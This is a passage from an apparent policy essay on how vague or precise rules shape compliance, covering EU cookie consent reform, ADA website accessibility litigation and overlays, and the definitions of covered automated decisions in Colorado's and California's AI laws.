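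The member states rejected both articles. On 21 October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position that keeps the cookie rules in the ePrivacy Directive and adds exemptions there (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The exemptions cover six purposes, including measuring contextual adverts, which are matched to the page and not to the reader. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that Germany thought three months was long enough. Germany and France had also opposed the browser setting, warning that it could harm European business.

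| Website | EU law in late 2026 | UK law since February 2026 | EU member states' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choir, login cookie | No consent | No consent | No consent |
| Museum, visitor statistics | Consent in most countries | No consent, but a notice and a way to object | No consent for audience measurement |
| Recipe site, advertising trackers | Consent | Consent | Consent, except for some contextual advertising |

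These changes would mostly help the museum, whose case was the uncertain one. They would do little for people tired of banners, because sites like the recipe site would still have to ask for consent. The lawyers Schöttle and Calabro (2025) reached the same conclusion about the Commission's original text in *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact*, and the removal of the browser setting strengthens it. According to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*, noyb wanted to keep the setting and blames its removal partly on lobbying by Google.

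Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) warns that authorities that have read the GDPR very broadly will read any new exemptions narrowly. If they did, an exemption meant to settle the museum's position would leave its lawyer arguing over what the new wording covers. The UK will be an early test, since the ICO's guidance calls the exceptions narrow but gives long lists of what they allow.

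Parliament has received more than 1,000 amendments to the omnibus and expects to settle its position in February 2027. Talks with the member states can start only after that, so the museum in Dublin will need its banner for some time.

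## The Americans with Disabilities Act and litigation without a technical standard

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) relies heavily on disabled people to enforce it. Title III bars businesses open to the public, such as shops, hotels and restaurants, from discriminating against disabled customers, who can sue without first complaining to an agency. If a customer wins, the court orders the business to remove the barrier and pay her lawyer, but the ADA gives her no damages. Some state laws do, including California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which sets minimum damages of $4,000 for each violation. A plaintiff can bring ADA and Unruh claims in one suit.

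Over the past decade, many of these disputes have been about websites. Blind customers usually browse with a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud, but it is little help when buttons have no labels and photographs have no descriptions. The Department of Justice has detailed standards for buildings but has never issued any for private websites. It asked for public comment in 2010 on web rules for businesses and governments, dropped the project in 2017, and resumed it in 2023 for governments only, according to its *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026).

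### How courts fill the gap

Guillermo Robles, who is blind, sued Domino's in 2016 because he could not order a pizza through its website or app. Domino's argued that it could not fairly be liable when the government had never said what makes a website accessible. In 2019 a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that the Act itself gave Domino's fair notice that disabled customers must have equal access, and left the trial court to decide whether the site provided it. In 2021, almost five years after Robles sued, the trial court found that the site did not provide equal access and awarded him $4,000 under California law.

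Judges usually turn for technical criteria to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium, an international standards body. The guidelines set specific requirements, such as a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. Business Law Today's *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA* notes that court orders, settlements and the Department of Justice have all cited WCAG. A careful business can therefore guess fairly well what a court would accept, although no federal rule protects a private site that meets the guidelines.

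The Act's coverage of online-only businesses is less clear. The court in the Domino's case relied on the link between the website and the company's physical restaurants. Launey and Vu (2026), lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw, a firm that advises businesses on these cases, report that federal and state appeals courts in California have held that the Act does not cover online-only businesses, while most federal trial judges in New York who have considered the question have held that it does. The federal appeals court that covers New York has not ruled. An online-only shop in Los Angeles that sells to customers in New York may be sued there, so the California rulings protect it only in part.

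### Who sues, and how cases end

Launey and Vu count the federal suits each year by searching court records for keywords and then reading the results to remove irrelevant cases.

| Year | All federal courts | New York | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 814 | 335 | 325 | 9 |
| 2018 | 2,258 | 1,564 | 576 | 10 |
| 2019 | 2,256 | 1,358 | 529 | 121 |
| 2020 | 2,523 | 1,694 | 302 | 223 |
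| 2021 | 2,895 | 2,074 | 185 | 360 |
| 2022 | 3,255 | 2,560 | 310 | 126 |
| 2023 | 2,794 | 2,152 | 385 | 30 |
| 2024 | 2,452 | 1,564 | 470 | 3 |
| 2025 | 3,117 | 1,021 | 961 | 4 |

Filings in New York fell by 60% between 2022 and 2025, partly because federal judges there began to demand more evidence that plaintiffs had really tried to use a site. The national total barely changed, as suits in Florida tripled and Illinois rose to third place with 585. Launey and Vu attribute the low number in California mainly to its courts' position on online-only businesses. But plaintiffs there file many suits in state court, which the table leaves out. Level Access, a company that sells accessibility services, counted more than 5,000 suits across state and federal courts in 2025.

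Only partial figures are available for 2026. The *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026), from Accessibility.com, counts 160 federal suits that month, 8% more than in September. Launey and Vu counted 281 in October 2025, but the two counts use different methods, so comparing them cannot show whether litigation has fallen. Of the 92 October complaints that Accessibility.com read closely, repeat plaintiffs brought 97%, a single law firm filed 34%, and 47% were against retailers. In two-thirds, the plaintiff asked for compensatory damages, which are available only under state law.

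Most cases settle because a business with an inaccessible site has few defences, according to Business Law Today. The terms are often confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many settlements lead to a usable website. A settlement covering a whole class of customers needs a judge's approval, and the Department of Justice objected to aspects of one such settlement in early 2026. Jenkins, Launey and Egan, also at Seyfarth, thought the Department's scrutiny might push more cases into private settlements.

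A business can sometimes win by fixing its site. Egan describes a New York case that the judge dismissed as moot because the defendant showed it had taken "commercially reasonable" steps to make its site accessible and the plaintiff offered no contrary evidence. But after reviewing three rulings from one month, Nakata (2026) concluded in *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026* that the outcome of a web case depends on where the plaintiff files it.

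### Settlements and overlays

Many businesses wait until someone sues before they repair their websites, because waiting can cost less. In an invented example, an online shop has a 10% chance of a suit each year, a suit costs $20,000 to settle, and the settlement requires a $40,000 repair. The shop has about a 41% chance of at least one suit in five years, so waiting costs about $24,600 on average, while repairing the site now costs $40,000. Like many owners, this calculation ignores the customers that a more accessible site would bring in.

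Some businesses buy an overlay, a vendor's script that runs in the visitor's browser each time a page loads and leaves the site's own code unchanged. It typically adds a toolbar for enlarging text or raising contrast, and tries to fill in missing information such as button labels. If the payment button is an unlabelled picture and the overlay labels it wrongly, a blind customer still cannot pay.

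At $500 a year, an overlay would be worth buying for the shop in the example if it cut the expected cost of suits by slightly more than a tenth. But installing one does not settle the legal question, which is whether disabled customers can use the site. The eyewear retailer Eyebobs was using an overlay from the vendor accessiBe when a blind customer sued it in 2021, and the settlement required it to undergo outside audits and train its staff. In 2025 accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million to settle a Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had falsely claimed its tool could make any website meet the WCAG guidelines.

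Overlays are a clear example of compliance effort that does little for the people the law protects. A shop buys something cheap and visible, as many sites did with consent banners, but the barrier often remains.

### The Berkeley lectures

An organisation can also avoid the cost of making something accessible by withdrawing it, as the University of California, Berkeley did in 2017. Berkeley is a public university, so it is subject to Title II of the Act, which requires state and local governments to provide equal access to their services unless doing so would fundamentally alter the service or impose an undue burden.

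Berkeley had put thousands of lectures on YouTube and iTunes U for anyone to watch free. The National Association of the Deaf complained in 2014 that many had no captions. The Department of Justice's *The United States' Findings and Conclusions Based on its Investigation* (2016) confirmed this. Investigators identified 543 videos on the YouTube channel, of which 75 had captions written by people. Many of the rest had automatic captions, which the investigators found inaccurate and incomplete. None of the 16 free online courses they reviewed in 2015 was fully accessible.

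The department told Berkeley to make its content accessible. In March 2017 the university instead moved its old recordings, more than 20,000 items, behind a campus login. *Clarifications On UC Berkeley's Accessibility Decision To Restrict Video Access* (Hill, 2017) reproduces the university's statement, which said that the material was three to ten years old and that much of it had little use. The university also wanted to stop people from copying lectures for profit. A spokesman said that captioning would cost at least $1 million and that people watched the older videos for less than eight minutes on average, according to a news report quoted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *More MOOC problems* (2017). That comes to about $50 an item.

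Some of this would have happened anyway. Berkeley had told the department in May 2015, more than a year before the findings, that it would restrict new recordings to enrolled students for "budget reasons". But in 2017 the university also withdrew its old recordings from the public, and it gave the department's demand as one of its reasons.

The withdrawal gave deaf people no accessible lectures, and it took lectures away from everyone else outside the university, including blind people who could have listened to them. The American Council of the Blind called it a "drastic measure". WebAIM's *UC Berkeley Decision Results in Universal Inaccessibility*, from an accessibility group at Utah State University, placed more blame on Berkeley, because captioning requirements predated the videos and other University of California campuses had long been adding captions.

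Vagueness explains little of this case. Berkeley knew that the Act covered it, and its own policy had used the WCAG guidelines as a technical standard since 2013. The problem was the cost of fixing an old archive that brought in no money. A court-approved agreement in December 2022 took more account of that cost, giving Berkeley three years to fix existing recordings and covering older ones on outside platforms such as YouTube only if they had at least 750 views. Vu (2022) thinks the department had recognised that a stricter demand might lead Berkeley to remove recordings permanently.

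### Employment after the Act

Economists have also asked whether employers responded to the Act by hiring fewer disabled people. Title I forbids employers to discriminate against disabled workers and requires them to make "reasonable accommodations", such as adapted equipment or flexible hours. It took effect in July 1992 for firms with at least 25 employees and two years later for those with at least 15. Employers had to guess what a court would think reasonable and, often, which workers it would count as disabled.

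Acemoglu and Angrist (2001), in *Consequences of Employment Protection?*, compared disabled and non-disabled people in the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey, before and after the Act took effect. They found a sharp drop in employment among disabled men of all working ages and disabled women under 40. The drop was larger in states where workers filed more discrimination charges under the Act, and in medium-sized firms, which were too big for the small-firm exemption but may have found the costs harder to absorb than large firms. Growth in disability benefits did not seem to explain the whole drop.

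*The Wage and Employment Effects of the Americans with Disabilities Act* (DeLeire, 2000) used a different government survey and estimated that employment among disabled men was 7.2 percentage points lower on average after the Act, while their wages did not change.

Several economists dispute the cause of the decline in employment among disabled people. Bound and Waidmann (2002, *Accounting for Recent Declines in Employment Rates among Working-Aged Men and Women with Disabilities*) found that the growth of disability insurance could account for much of it, since easier access to benefits gives people a reason to stop working. Hotchkiss (2004, *A Closer Look at the Employment Impact of the Americans with Disabilities Act*) attributed it to a change in who reported a disability. If people who are already out of work begin to describe themselves as disabled, the employment rate of disabled people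 falls even though nobody has lost a job.

Jolls and Prescott (2004), in *Disaggregating Employment Protection*, better isolated the law's effect by comparing states that already required accommodation before 1992, where the federal Act changed little, with states where the requirement was new. In the second group, employment of disabled people fell soon after the Act took effect. The later decline did not follow the same pattern and probably had other causes. Jolls and Prescott attributed the early fall to the duty to accommodate rather than to fear of lawsuits over dismissals.

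The law therefore seems likely to have had a temporary effect, but the large and lasting effect that the national figures suggest is doubtful. Either way, an employer who rejects a disabled applicant to avoid these costs is breaking the Act, which is undercompliance. The studies also cannot show that vagueness caused such rejections, because accommodations would cost money even if the law defined them exactly.

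### Whether the suits are abusive

Business groups consider much ADA litigation abusive. Perry and Liegel (2023), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute, describe a "litigation cottage industry" in which lawyers harm small businesses by filing in bulk to collect fees, sometimes with false allegations. The high share of repeat plaintiffs is consistent with this description but does not show that the complaints are wrong. WebAIM's 2025 automated survey of a million home pages found failures to meet the WCAG guidelines on 94.8% of them, and the true figure is probably higher because automated tests miss many barriers.

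Bulk filing may be a product of weak remedies, as *The Perversity of Limited Civil Rights Remedies* (Bagenstos, 2006) argues. A blind customer who cannot use a shop's website will usually go to another shop. If she sues under federal law, the most she can win is a repair to a site she no longer needs, so few people in her position sue. Lawyers can still earn fees, but each case pays so little that the work is worthwhile only if they file many similar complaints for a few willing clients. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that a plaintiff cannot collect fees merely because the suit prompted the defendant to fix the problem voluntarily. A lawyer who sends a warning may therefore get the site fixed and earn nothing, so lawyers have a reason to sue first and settle quickly.

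On this view, limiting remedies further would leave more barriers in place without producing better suits. Some bills in Congress would give businesses time to fix a site before anyone could sue. They would probably reduce opportunistic filing, but a business could then safely do nothing until its first warning letter. The Regulatory Review's *Debunking Disability Enforcement Myths* (2021) adds that Congress plainly expected private suits, as it had with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and that decades of evidence show the ADA has been enforced too little.

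California complicates Bagenstos's argument. Its minimum damages give ordinary customers a reason to sue, yet serial plaintiffs file there too. Damages may attract ordinary plaintiffs without displacing serial ones, which also matters to legislators deciding whether to allow private suits under AI laws.

The evidence on private websites points mainly to undercompliance. Most sites fail, and businesses misdirect much of what they spend, with many paying for settlements or overlays before repairs. Some online-only businesses may have improved their sites when the Act did not require it, but nobody seems to have measured how many, and any improvements would have benefited their customers. Uncertainty about scope makes the litigation worse by encouraging lawyers to choose friendly courts, but it cannot be the main reason that sites fail, because the sites of businesses that the Act clearly covers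 fail too.

### A precise standard for public websites

In April 2024 the Department of Justice adopted a technical standard for state and local governments, but private businesses still have none. The rule requires state and local government websites and apps to meet version 2.1 of the WCAG guidelines at Level AA, the middle of three levels. It exempts some content, including archived pages and most older documents, such as PDFs and spreadsheets, that people do not currently need in order to use a service. Governments serving at least 50,000 people had until 24 April 2026 to comply, and smaller ones had another year.

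As the first deadline approached, some officials planned to delete documents that the rule probably exempted. Axios' *New ADA rule triggers online document purge* (2026) reported that Urbandale, Iowa, was likely to remove "a significant number" of its roughly 3,000 online documents, and that Ankeny was taking down old, little-used files. Residents could still request copies. Daniel Van Sant, a disability policy expert at the Harkin Institute, told Axios that removing older documents might be unnecessary. Minot Daily News' *Officials say federal accessibility rule could erase government website content* (2026) reported that the director of North Dakota's League of Cities told legislators the best way to comply was "probably to delete portions of your website".

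Fargo's chief information officer knew about the exemption and did not expect to remove any old files. Fargo and Urbandale faced the same rule, so they probably differed in how closely officials had read it, how much they feared a lawsuit, or how much they valued the old files. Deleting an exempt budget report because of legal risk is defensive overcompliance, and here it happened under a fairly precise rule. But the reports cover only a few cities, some of the deletions were routine cleanup, and none of the cities could say how many documents it had removed because of the rule.

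Four days before the first deadline, the department postponed both deadlines by a year. Larger governments now have until 26 April 2027, and smaller ones and special districts, such as water boards, have until 26 April 2028. The department cited shortages of staff and money and concluded that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. It estimated that the rule would cost $16.9 billion in the first year and about $2 billion each year after that. A clearer standard can stop governments from wasting money on the wrong repairs, but it would not remove those costs.

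The department also argued that the standard was less precise than it looked. The rule adopts a fixed 2018 text, but that text is labeled outdated in a banner and links to explanatory web pages that its publishers can change at any time. This is a weak reason to call the requirements uncertain, since the department acknowledges that the binding text has not changed. Publishing a stable copy of the guidance would easily fix the problem.

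Disability groups opposed any delay, arguing that the rule was already a compromise after 14 years of debate. The department may now propose substantive changes to the rule, and a city unsure whether the standard will survive has less reason to start complying. Governments must still make their services accessible under the older, general duty in Title II. The department acknowledged that, in the meantime, some disabled people may have to ask for an accessible copy of a document and wait for it.

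## How Colorado and California define the decisions that count

The main scope question for a shop worried about the ADA is whether the Act covers its website. A firm that uses software to help make decisions about people in Colorado or California has about six scope questions: what kind of technology the law covers, which areas of life it protects, which decisions in those areas count, how much the tool has to contribute, whether small firms are exempt, and whether an exclusion applies. The law covers a tool only if the tool passes every test, so a vague test matters only for tools that the clearer tests have not already ruled out.

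Colorado has defined these decisions twice, first in its 2024 act, now repealed, and then in the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. Legislators introduced the bill on 1 May 2026 and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the law firm Proskauer. Its influence test comes from a framework that a state working group had already proposed, as Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains, so the drafting was less rushed than those dates suggest. California's ADMT rules sit under its consumer privacy law and, like Colorado's new act, apply from 1 January 2027.

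| Test | Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | Colorado's 2026 act | California's ADMT rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems | Anything that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person | Anything that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making |
| Area of life | Work, credit, housing, insurance, education and health care, among others | Education, employment, housing, finance and lending, insurance, health care, essential government services | Education, employment, housing, finance and lending, health care |
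| Type of decision | Decisions that significantly affect access | Access, eligibility, selection and pay, plus prices or terms likely to limit access materially | Providing or denying the service or opportunity |
| Influence | The output assists the decision and could alter it | The output is a "non-de minimis factor" and affects the outcome | The firm uses the output to decide without human involvement |
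| Size of firm | Exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees | No minimum | Revenue of about $28 million, or data on 100,000 people or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing data |
| Exclusions | Narrow procedural tasks, among others | Listed software, summarising tools, some chatbots, routine low-stakes processes, advertising, fraud prevention | No opt-out duty for hiring or admissions tools that assess only ability and do so without unlawful discrimination |

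The California column is based on Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), a comparison written for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The 50-employee figure comes from Tech Jacks Solutions, a website on AI compliance.

### The technology, the decision and the firm

The new Colorado act's basic definition of the technology does not mention artificial intelligence. Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* points out that the definition covers many tools that employers used long before the recent AI boom, whereas the 2024 act covered only AI, a term that laws usually reserve for systems that make some kind of inference. The new definition is therefore broader, and the act relies on its exclusions and influence test to reduce the number of tools it covers.

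In employment, the act covers only work that creates an employer-employee relationship, so it doesn't cover a company's choice of freelance couriers. Littler, which advises employers, also reads the act as excluding applicants who live in other states, but the text is less clear. The act's definition of a consumer includes "a job applicant who is a Colorado resident" and any individual whose "opportunity in Colorado is evaluated" by a firm that does business there. A Kansan who applies for a job in Denver doesn't meet the first description but seems to meet the second.

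The Colorado Department of Law has tried to clarify some of the act's boundaries in its draft rules. Its August draft defines a financial or lending service as credit, money transfers, deposit or checking accounts, check cashing and instalment plans. The list omits investment advice, so a brokerage can tell fairly quickly that much of its business is outside the act.

Colorado also counts decisions about price and terms if they are likely to materially limit a person's access. In one example from the August draft, a landlord demands two months' rent as a deposit instead of one because of an automated risk score. California counts only decisions to provide or deny something, so the larger deposit would apparently fall outside its rules unless it amounted to a refusal.

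California's size test excludes many firms, whatever software they use. A two-person letting agency that scores tenants will usually be below all three thresholds. The same agency in Denver would have to comply, and so would a housing charity, because Colorado's act has no minimum size and applies to nonprofits.

Colorado partly exempts hospitals covered by HIPAA. A Denver hospital must follow the act when it uses software to rank nurses applying for jobs, but when it uses software to rank patients by urgency, it need only tell patients in general terms that it uses advanced technologies.

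Some exclusions are hard to apply because their wording is circular. Colorado's act, for example, exempts routine scheduling from its definition of a consequential decision only where the scheduling does not "materially influence" such things as compensation. But the act defines "materially influence" as something an ADMT output does to a consequential decision. Read literally, this means a retailer cannot determine whether its rota is a consequential decision without already knowing the answer. A court would probably give the phrase its ordinary meaning here, but the retailer would still have to decide how large an effect on pay is material.

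The act also does not settle which firm must comply when one runs the tool and another relies on it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published on 11 August, gives the example of a staffing agency that runs the software and an employer that acts on the result, and asks the public which of them should be responsible for the notices.

### How much the tool must contribute

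The "substantial factor" test in the 2024 act was easy to satisfy despite its name, because the system only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering it. A score that a manager read and ignored could still qualify, since it could have changed her decision.

To be covered by the 2026 act, a tool must "materially influence" the decision. Its output must be a non-de minimis (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must also affect the outcome. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. A score that the decision-maker ignores fails this test. It is not entirely clear what it takes to affect an outcome, because the act says that a tool can do so "by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how somebody makes the decision. One reader could conclude that any ranking a recruiter uses affects the outcome, and another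 that the ranking must have made a difference.

Under California's rules, technology is considered to "substantially replace" human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. An employee who approves outputs without reviewing them does not meet the second requirement.

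Suppose a bank uses a score to help decide on a loan. If an officer reads the applicant's file, gives the score some weight and is free to disagree with it, both Colorado acts cover the tool and California's rules do not. If the officer ignores the score and decides from the file, only Colorado's 2024 act covers it. If the system refuses the loan automatically, all three cover it.

Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, notes that Colorado's definition of material influence does not address the role of the person who uses the output. In California, a firm can take a tool outside the rules by giving a trained employee the time and authority to decide, which may be good for applicants if the employee really decides. In Colorado, human involvement does not by itself take a tool out of the act, though the attorney general's rules have since given human involvement a large role.

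A mistake about coverage also has greater consequences in California. Before collecting personal information for a covered tool, a business must explain how the tool works, what kind of output it produces and how the business would make the decision for somebody who opts out. It must usually let people opt out or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Colorado's new act requires less than either California's rules or the Colorado act it replaced. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists what the legislature dropped, including mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care.

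### Two readings of "de minimis"

The 2026 act does not define "de minimis", but it lets the attorney general clarify the influence test with presumptions, examples and objective indicators. The August notice offered two definitions and asked the public to choose between them.

Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis if it has only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome. A factor is not de minimis just because others mattered more. To apply the standard, a firm considers whether the person deciding looked at the output first, whether the decision matched it, whether she saw the primary evidence or only the output, and whether her judgment was independent.

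Standard 2 defines a de minimis factor as one that is not a "substantial factor", and an output may be de minimis if independent factors played a significantly larger role. The firm considers how much other information the person reviewed, whether that information supported the outcome, and whether the person had the knowledge and authority to decide for herself. These questions are close to California's test of human involvement. Standard 2 is a generous reading of the statute, because people do not ordinarily call a factor trivial just because it is less than substantial.

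Both standards include the same presumption about outputs such as scores, ranks, predictions and thresholds. The department would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person the decision was about, if the decision-maker reviewed it or the firm used it to screen what she saw, and if it was consistent with the outcome.

The firm could then rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, it might show that the decision-maker never saw the output, recorded her own judgment before seeing it, or applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade average. Under Standard 2, it would show that she independently reviewed substantial other information, that the outcome was consistent with that information, and that she had the authority and understanding to decide.

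The two standards give different answers for some applicants. Suppose an employer averages an automated score with scores from four interviewers, weighting all five equally, and the pass mark is 70. One applicant averages 60 from the interviewers and gets 50 from the software. Her total is 58, and she would have failed without the software too. Another averages 72 from the interviewers and gets 50 from the software. His total is 67.6, so he fails only because of the software.

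A fifth of the total is more than trifling, so Standard 1 would almost certainly cover both decisions. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interviewers played a significantly larger role in both cases. That argument should work for the woman, whose interview scores also pointed to rejection, but it should fail for the man, because his interview scores were high enough to pass and his rejection is therefore not consistent with the other information. At least in this example, Standard 2 comes close to a test of whether the software changed the result.

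Industry groups mostly wanted a test of that kind. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked the department to count an output only when the decision-maker substantially relied on it, and suggested testing whether the outcome would plausibly have been different without it. SIFMA, a securities industry group, backed Standard 2 in its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026) and argued that only sorting cases for human review is not material influence. CCIA, another technology trade association, described Colorado's threshold as significantly lower than California's in its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026).

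If firms had to notify applicants only when the software changed the result, they would send fewer notices, but the rule would often be difficult to apply. In the example, the formula shows exactly what the software contributed. But a recruiter who glances at a score while reading a résumé may not know herself whether it changed her mind.

### Agreement and causation

The department released a revised draft on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the draft's adoption of Standard 2 but objected that it kept the presumption for outputs consistent with the outcome. He argued that a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion as the software for her own reasons would trigger the presumption, and that this would happen more often as the software became more accurate. He also thought the presumption conflicted with the statute, which requires that the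 output actually affect the outcome.

A hypothetical example illustrates the strength of this objection. Suppose a recruiter sees the software's recommendations for 500 applicants but ignores them. She rejects 400, and the software also recommends rejecting 400. If their judgments are unrelated, the software will still have recommended rejecting about 320 of the 400 people she rejected. The August draft would presume that it influenced all 320 rejections, although it influenced none. If both were good judges, they would agree even more often.

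Agreement is therefore weak evidence of influence. But the department has a practical reason to start by presuming influence, because only the employer can find out how its recruiter made a decision. If the state had to prove influence in each case, an employer could avoid the act by keeping no records.

Consumer groups thought the drafts were already too lenient. EPIC, a privacy research and advocacy organisation, commented with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. In July, EPIC (2026) urged the department to close loopholes in the act itself. In October, after its lawyer testified at the public hearing, EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that firms could use some provisions to evade responsibility. Standard 2 gives some grounds for this worry. If a firm could show that a qualified employee had reviewed the file, it would owe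 a rejected applicant no explanation, even if the software had also contributed to the decision, and the applicant would have no way to check.

The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text as presuming that a tool influenced a decision when it produces a score, rank or similar output about a person and the employer reviews that output "before or during the decision-making process". The passages he quotes no longer require the output to match the decision, and an employer can now use a mismatch to help rebut the presumption.

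The Chamber had asked the department to remove the matching condition because it wanted a narrower presumption. Removing the condition instead extends the presumption from 320 of the recruiter's rejections to all 400. The employer can easily rebut it for the 80 people whom the software would have accepted, which leaves the same 320.

To rebut the presumption for those 320, the employer needs evidence that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and that she had the authority, the expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. The rules include an example in which a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews each candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. He cannot rebut it if he hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

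Whether the act covers a tool can therefore depend on how an employee uses it and may vary between applicants. If a recruiter reads the top 20 of 500 résumés and rejects the other 480 because of their rank, the employer may be able to rebut the presumption for those 20, but not for the rest. The employer must also post a notice before it uses the tool, when it cannot yet know how carefully she will review each applicant. The simplest course is to treat the tool as covered for everyone.

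Proving that a tool is outside the act may also take as much time as complying. If the recruiter spends two minutes recording her reasons for each of 400 rejections, the notes take about 13 hours. If the employer accepts that the act applies, it can instead add a standard explanation to its rejection emails and review the cases of those who ask. If 20 people ask and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take ten hours. An employer whose recruiter already reads every résumé would have little reason to dispute whether the act applies, and the applicants would learn something useful. According to Staney, however, the employer must confirm a request within 10 days, finish the review within 45, and may not use AI to help with it.

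### Five tools under three laws

The three influence tests can classify the same tools very differently. In the examples below, a retailer uses the first three tools, a bank uses the fourth, and a university uses the fifth to choose its graduate trainees. All three are large enough for California's rules to apply. The entries for Colorado's 2026 act rely on the statute, the August standards and the adopted rules that Staney quotes.

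| Tool and how the firm uses it | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's 2026 act | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé ranker: a recruiter reads the top 20 and rejects the rest unread | In | In | In |
| Interview summariser: it condenses answers without giving opinions, and the interviewer decides | Unclear | Out | Out |
| Shift scheduler: a manager who understands it checks and can change the rota | Unclear | Unclear | Out |
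| General chatbot: a loan officer asks it about an applicant, then reads the file and decides | In | Unclear | Out |
| Fixed cut-off: a spreadsheet formula rejects anyone with a grade average below 3.0 | Out | Unclear | In |

Every law covers the résumé ranker because nobody reads most of the résumés. If a recruiter with the authority to override the ranking properly considered every applicant, California's rules would no longer apply. Colorado's 2024 act would still have covered the ranker, because the ranking could have altered the recruiter's decision.

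The interview summariser shows how a more precise definition can help. The 2024 act left the retailer to decide whether summarising an interview was a narrow procedural task or assistance that could alter the decision. Under the 2026 act, the main question was whether a remark such as the one about teamwork counted as an inference. It would under the August notice, which defines an inference as "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion". A retailer that wants to stay outside the act can therefore set the tool to report only what candidates said. Some doubt remains because one of the act's two exclusions for summaries covers information "for human review of administrative processing", which could mean only office paperwork. The other exclusion has no such limit.

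Colorado's 2026 act left it unclear whether the shift scheduler is covered, partly because its wording about compensation is circular. The act plainly does not cover a rota that only rearranges the same number of hours at the same pay, but it might cover one that gives the best-paid shifts to workers with the highest punctuality scores. In California, coverage depends on whether a manager checks the rota. If the software published it without anyone checking, the state's rules would probably apply, since shifts determine an hourly worker's pay.

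The chatbot is harder to classify when, for example, the loan officer pastes in an applicant's details and asks whether her irregular income is a problem. Under the 2024 act, the answer assists his decision and could alter it. The 2026 act excludes a chatbot only if it communicates with consumers, is not "intended by a person" to be used in consequential decisions, and has a policy that prohibits such use. The loan officer is asking as a bank employee, not as a consumer, and he may himself be the person who intends to use it in a decision. Without the exclusion, the presumption applies, and the bank must rely on his reading of the file to rebut it. If he had asked a general question about freelancers' incomes without mentioning the applicant, the chatbot would not have processed her personal data, and the act would not have applied.

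The chatbot's maker is in a clearer position than the bank, because its duties arise only if it marketed, configured or licensed the product for consequential decisions, or provided for that use in some similar way. The bank may not even know that its officer consulted a chatbot, so it cannot be sure that its notices are complete. It could ban chatbots, but its officers could then no longer use them for harmless tasks such as drafting letters. CCIA asked for a presumption that general-purpose tools are outside the act whenever a person retains full authority over the decision. That would reassure the bank, but the presumption would apply even if the officer always did what the chatbot recommended.

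The spreadsheet is the simplest of the five tools and one of the hardest to classify. The 2024 act would not have covered it, because a fixed formula makes no inference. The 2026 act excludes spreadsheets that do not use machine learning, but only if they "require human analysis", and no person does any analysis when a formula rejects an applicant. Standard 1 would have let a firm rebut the presumption by showing that it had applied a documented cut-off. Crenshaw reports that the October draft also recognised consistently applied cut-offs as grounds for rebuttal, but he wanted the department to confirm that the act does not cover such tools at all, because they involve no discretion.

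That argument makes sense if the law is meant to control unpredictable software, but less sense if it is meant to ensure that a person considers each applicant, because a formula leaves no room for that. California's test follows the second idea, so its rules seem to cover the spreadsheet, although they are generally narrower and don't cover the chatbot. The university could reply that a person made the decision when she chose 3.0 as the cut-off, but she chose it before anyone applied, and the three-part test requires someone to review the output and other relevant information.

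These uncertainties also make the law's cost hard to estimate. Crenshaw complains that the department has published no quantitative analysis of the costs to businesses. According to the Colorado Attorney General, state law allowed anyone to request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposed rules' publication. Any estimate would have to start with the number of tools covered, and whether the scheduler, the chatbot and the spreadsheet are covered depends on readings of the act that nobody has yet tested in court.

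### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act's notice and review duties, and the act gives applicants no new right to sue. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must generally give the firm 60 days to fix it before taking action. He can skip this step if the firm violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's time.

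In the earlier yes-or-no model, these provisions would tend to encourage undercompliance. A firm that honestly misjudges whether the act covers its scheduler will probably get a warning and two months to post a notice, so it has little reason to spend much on compliance in advance.

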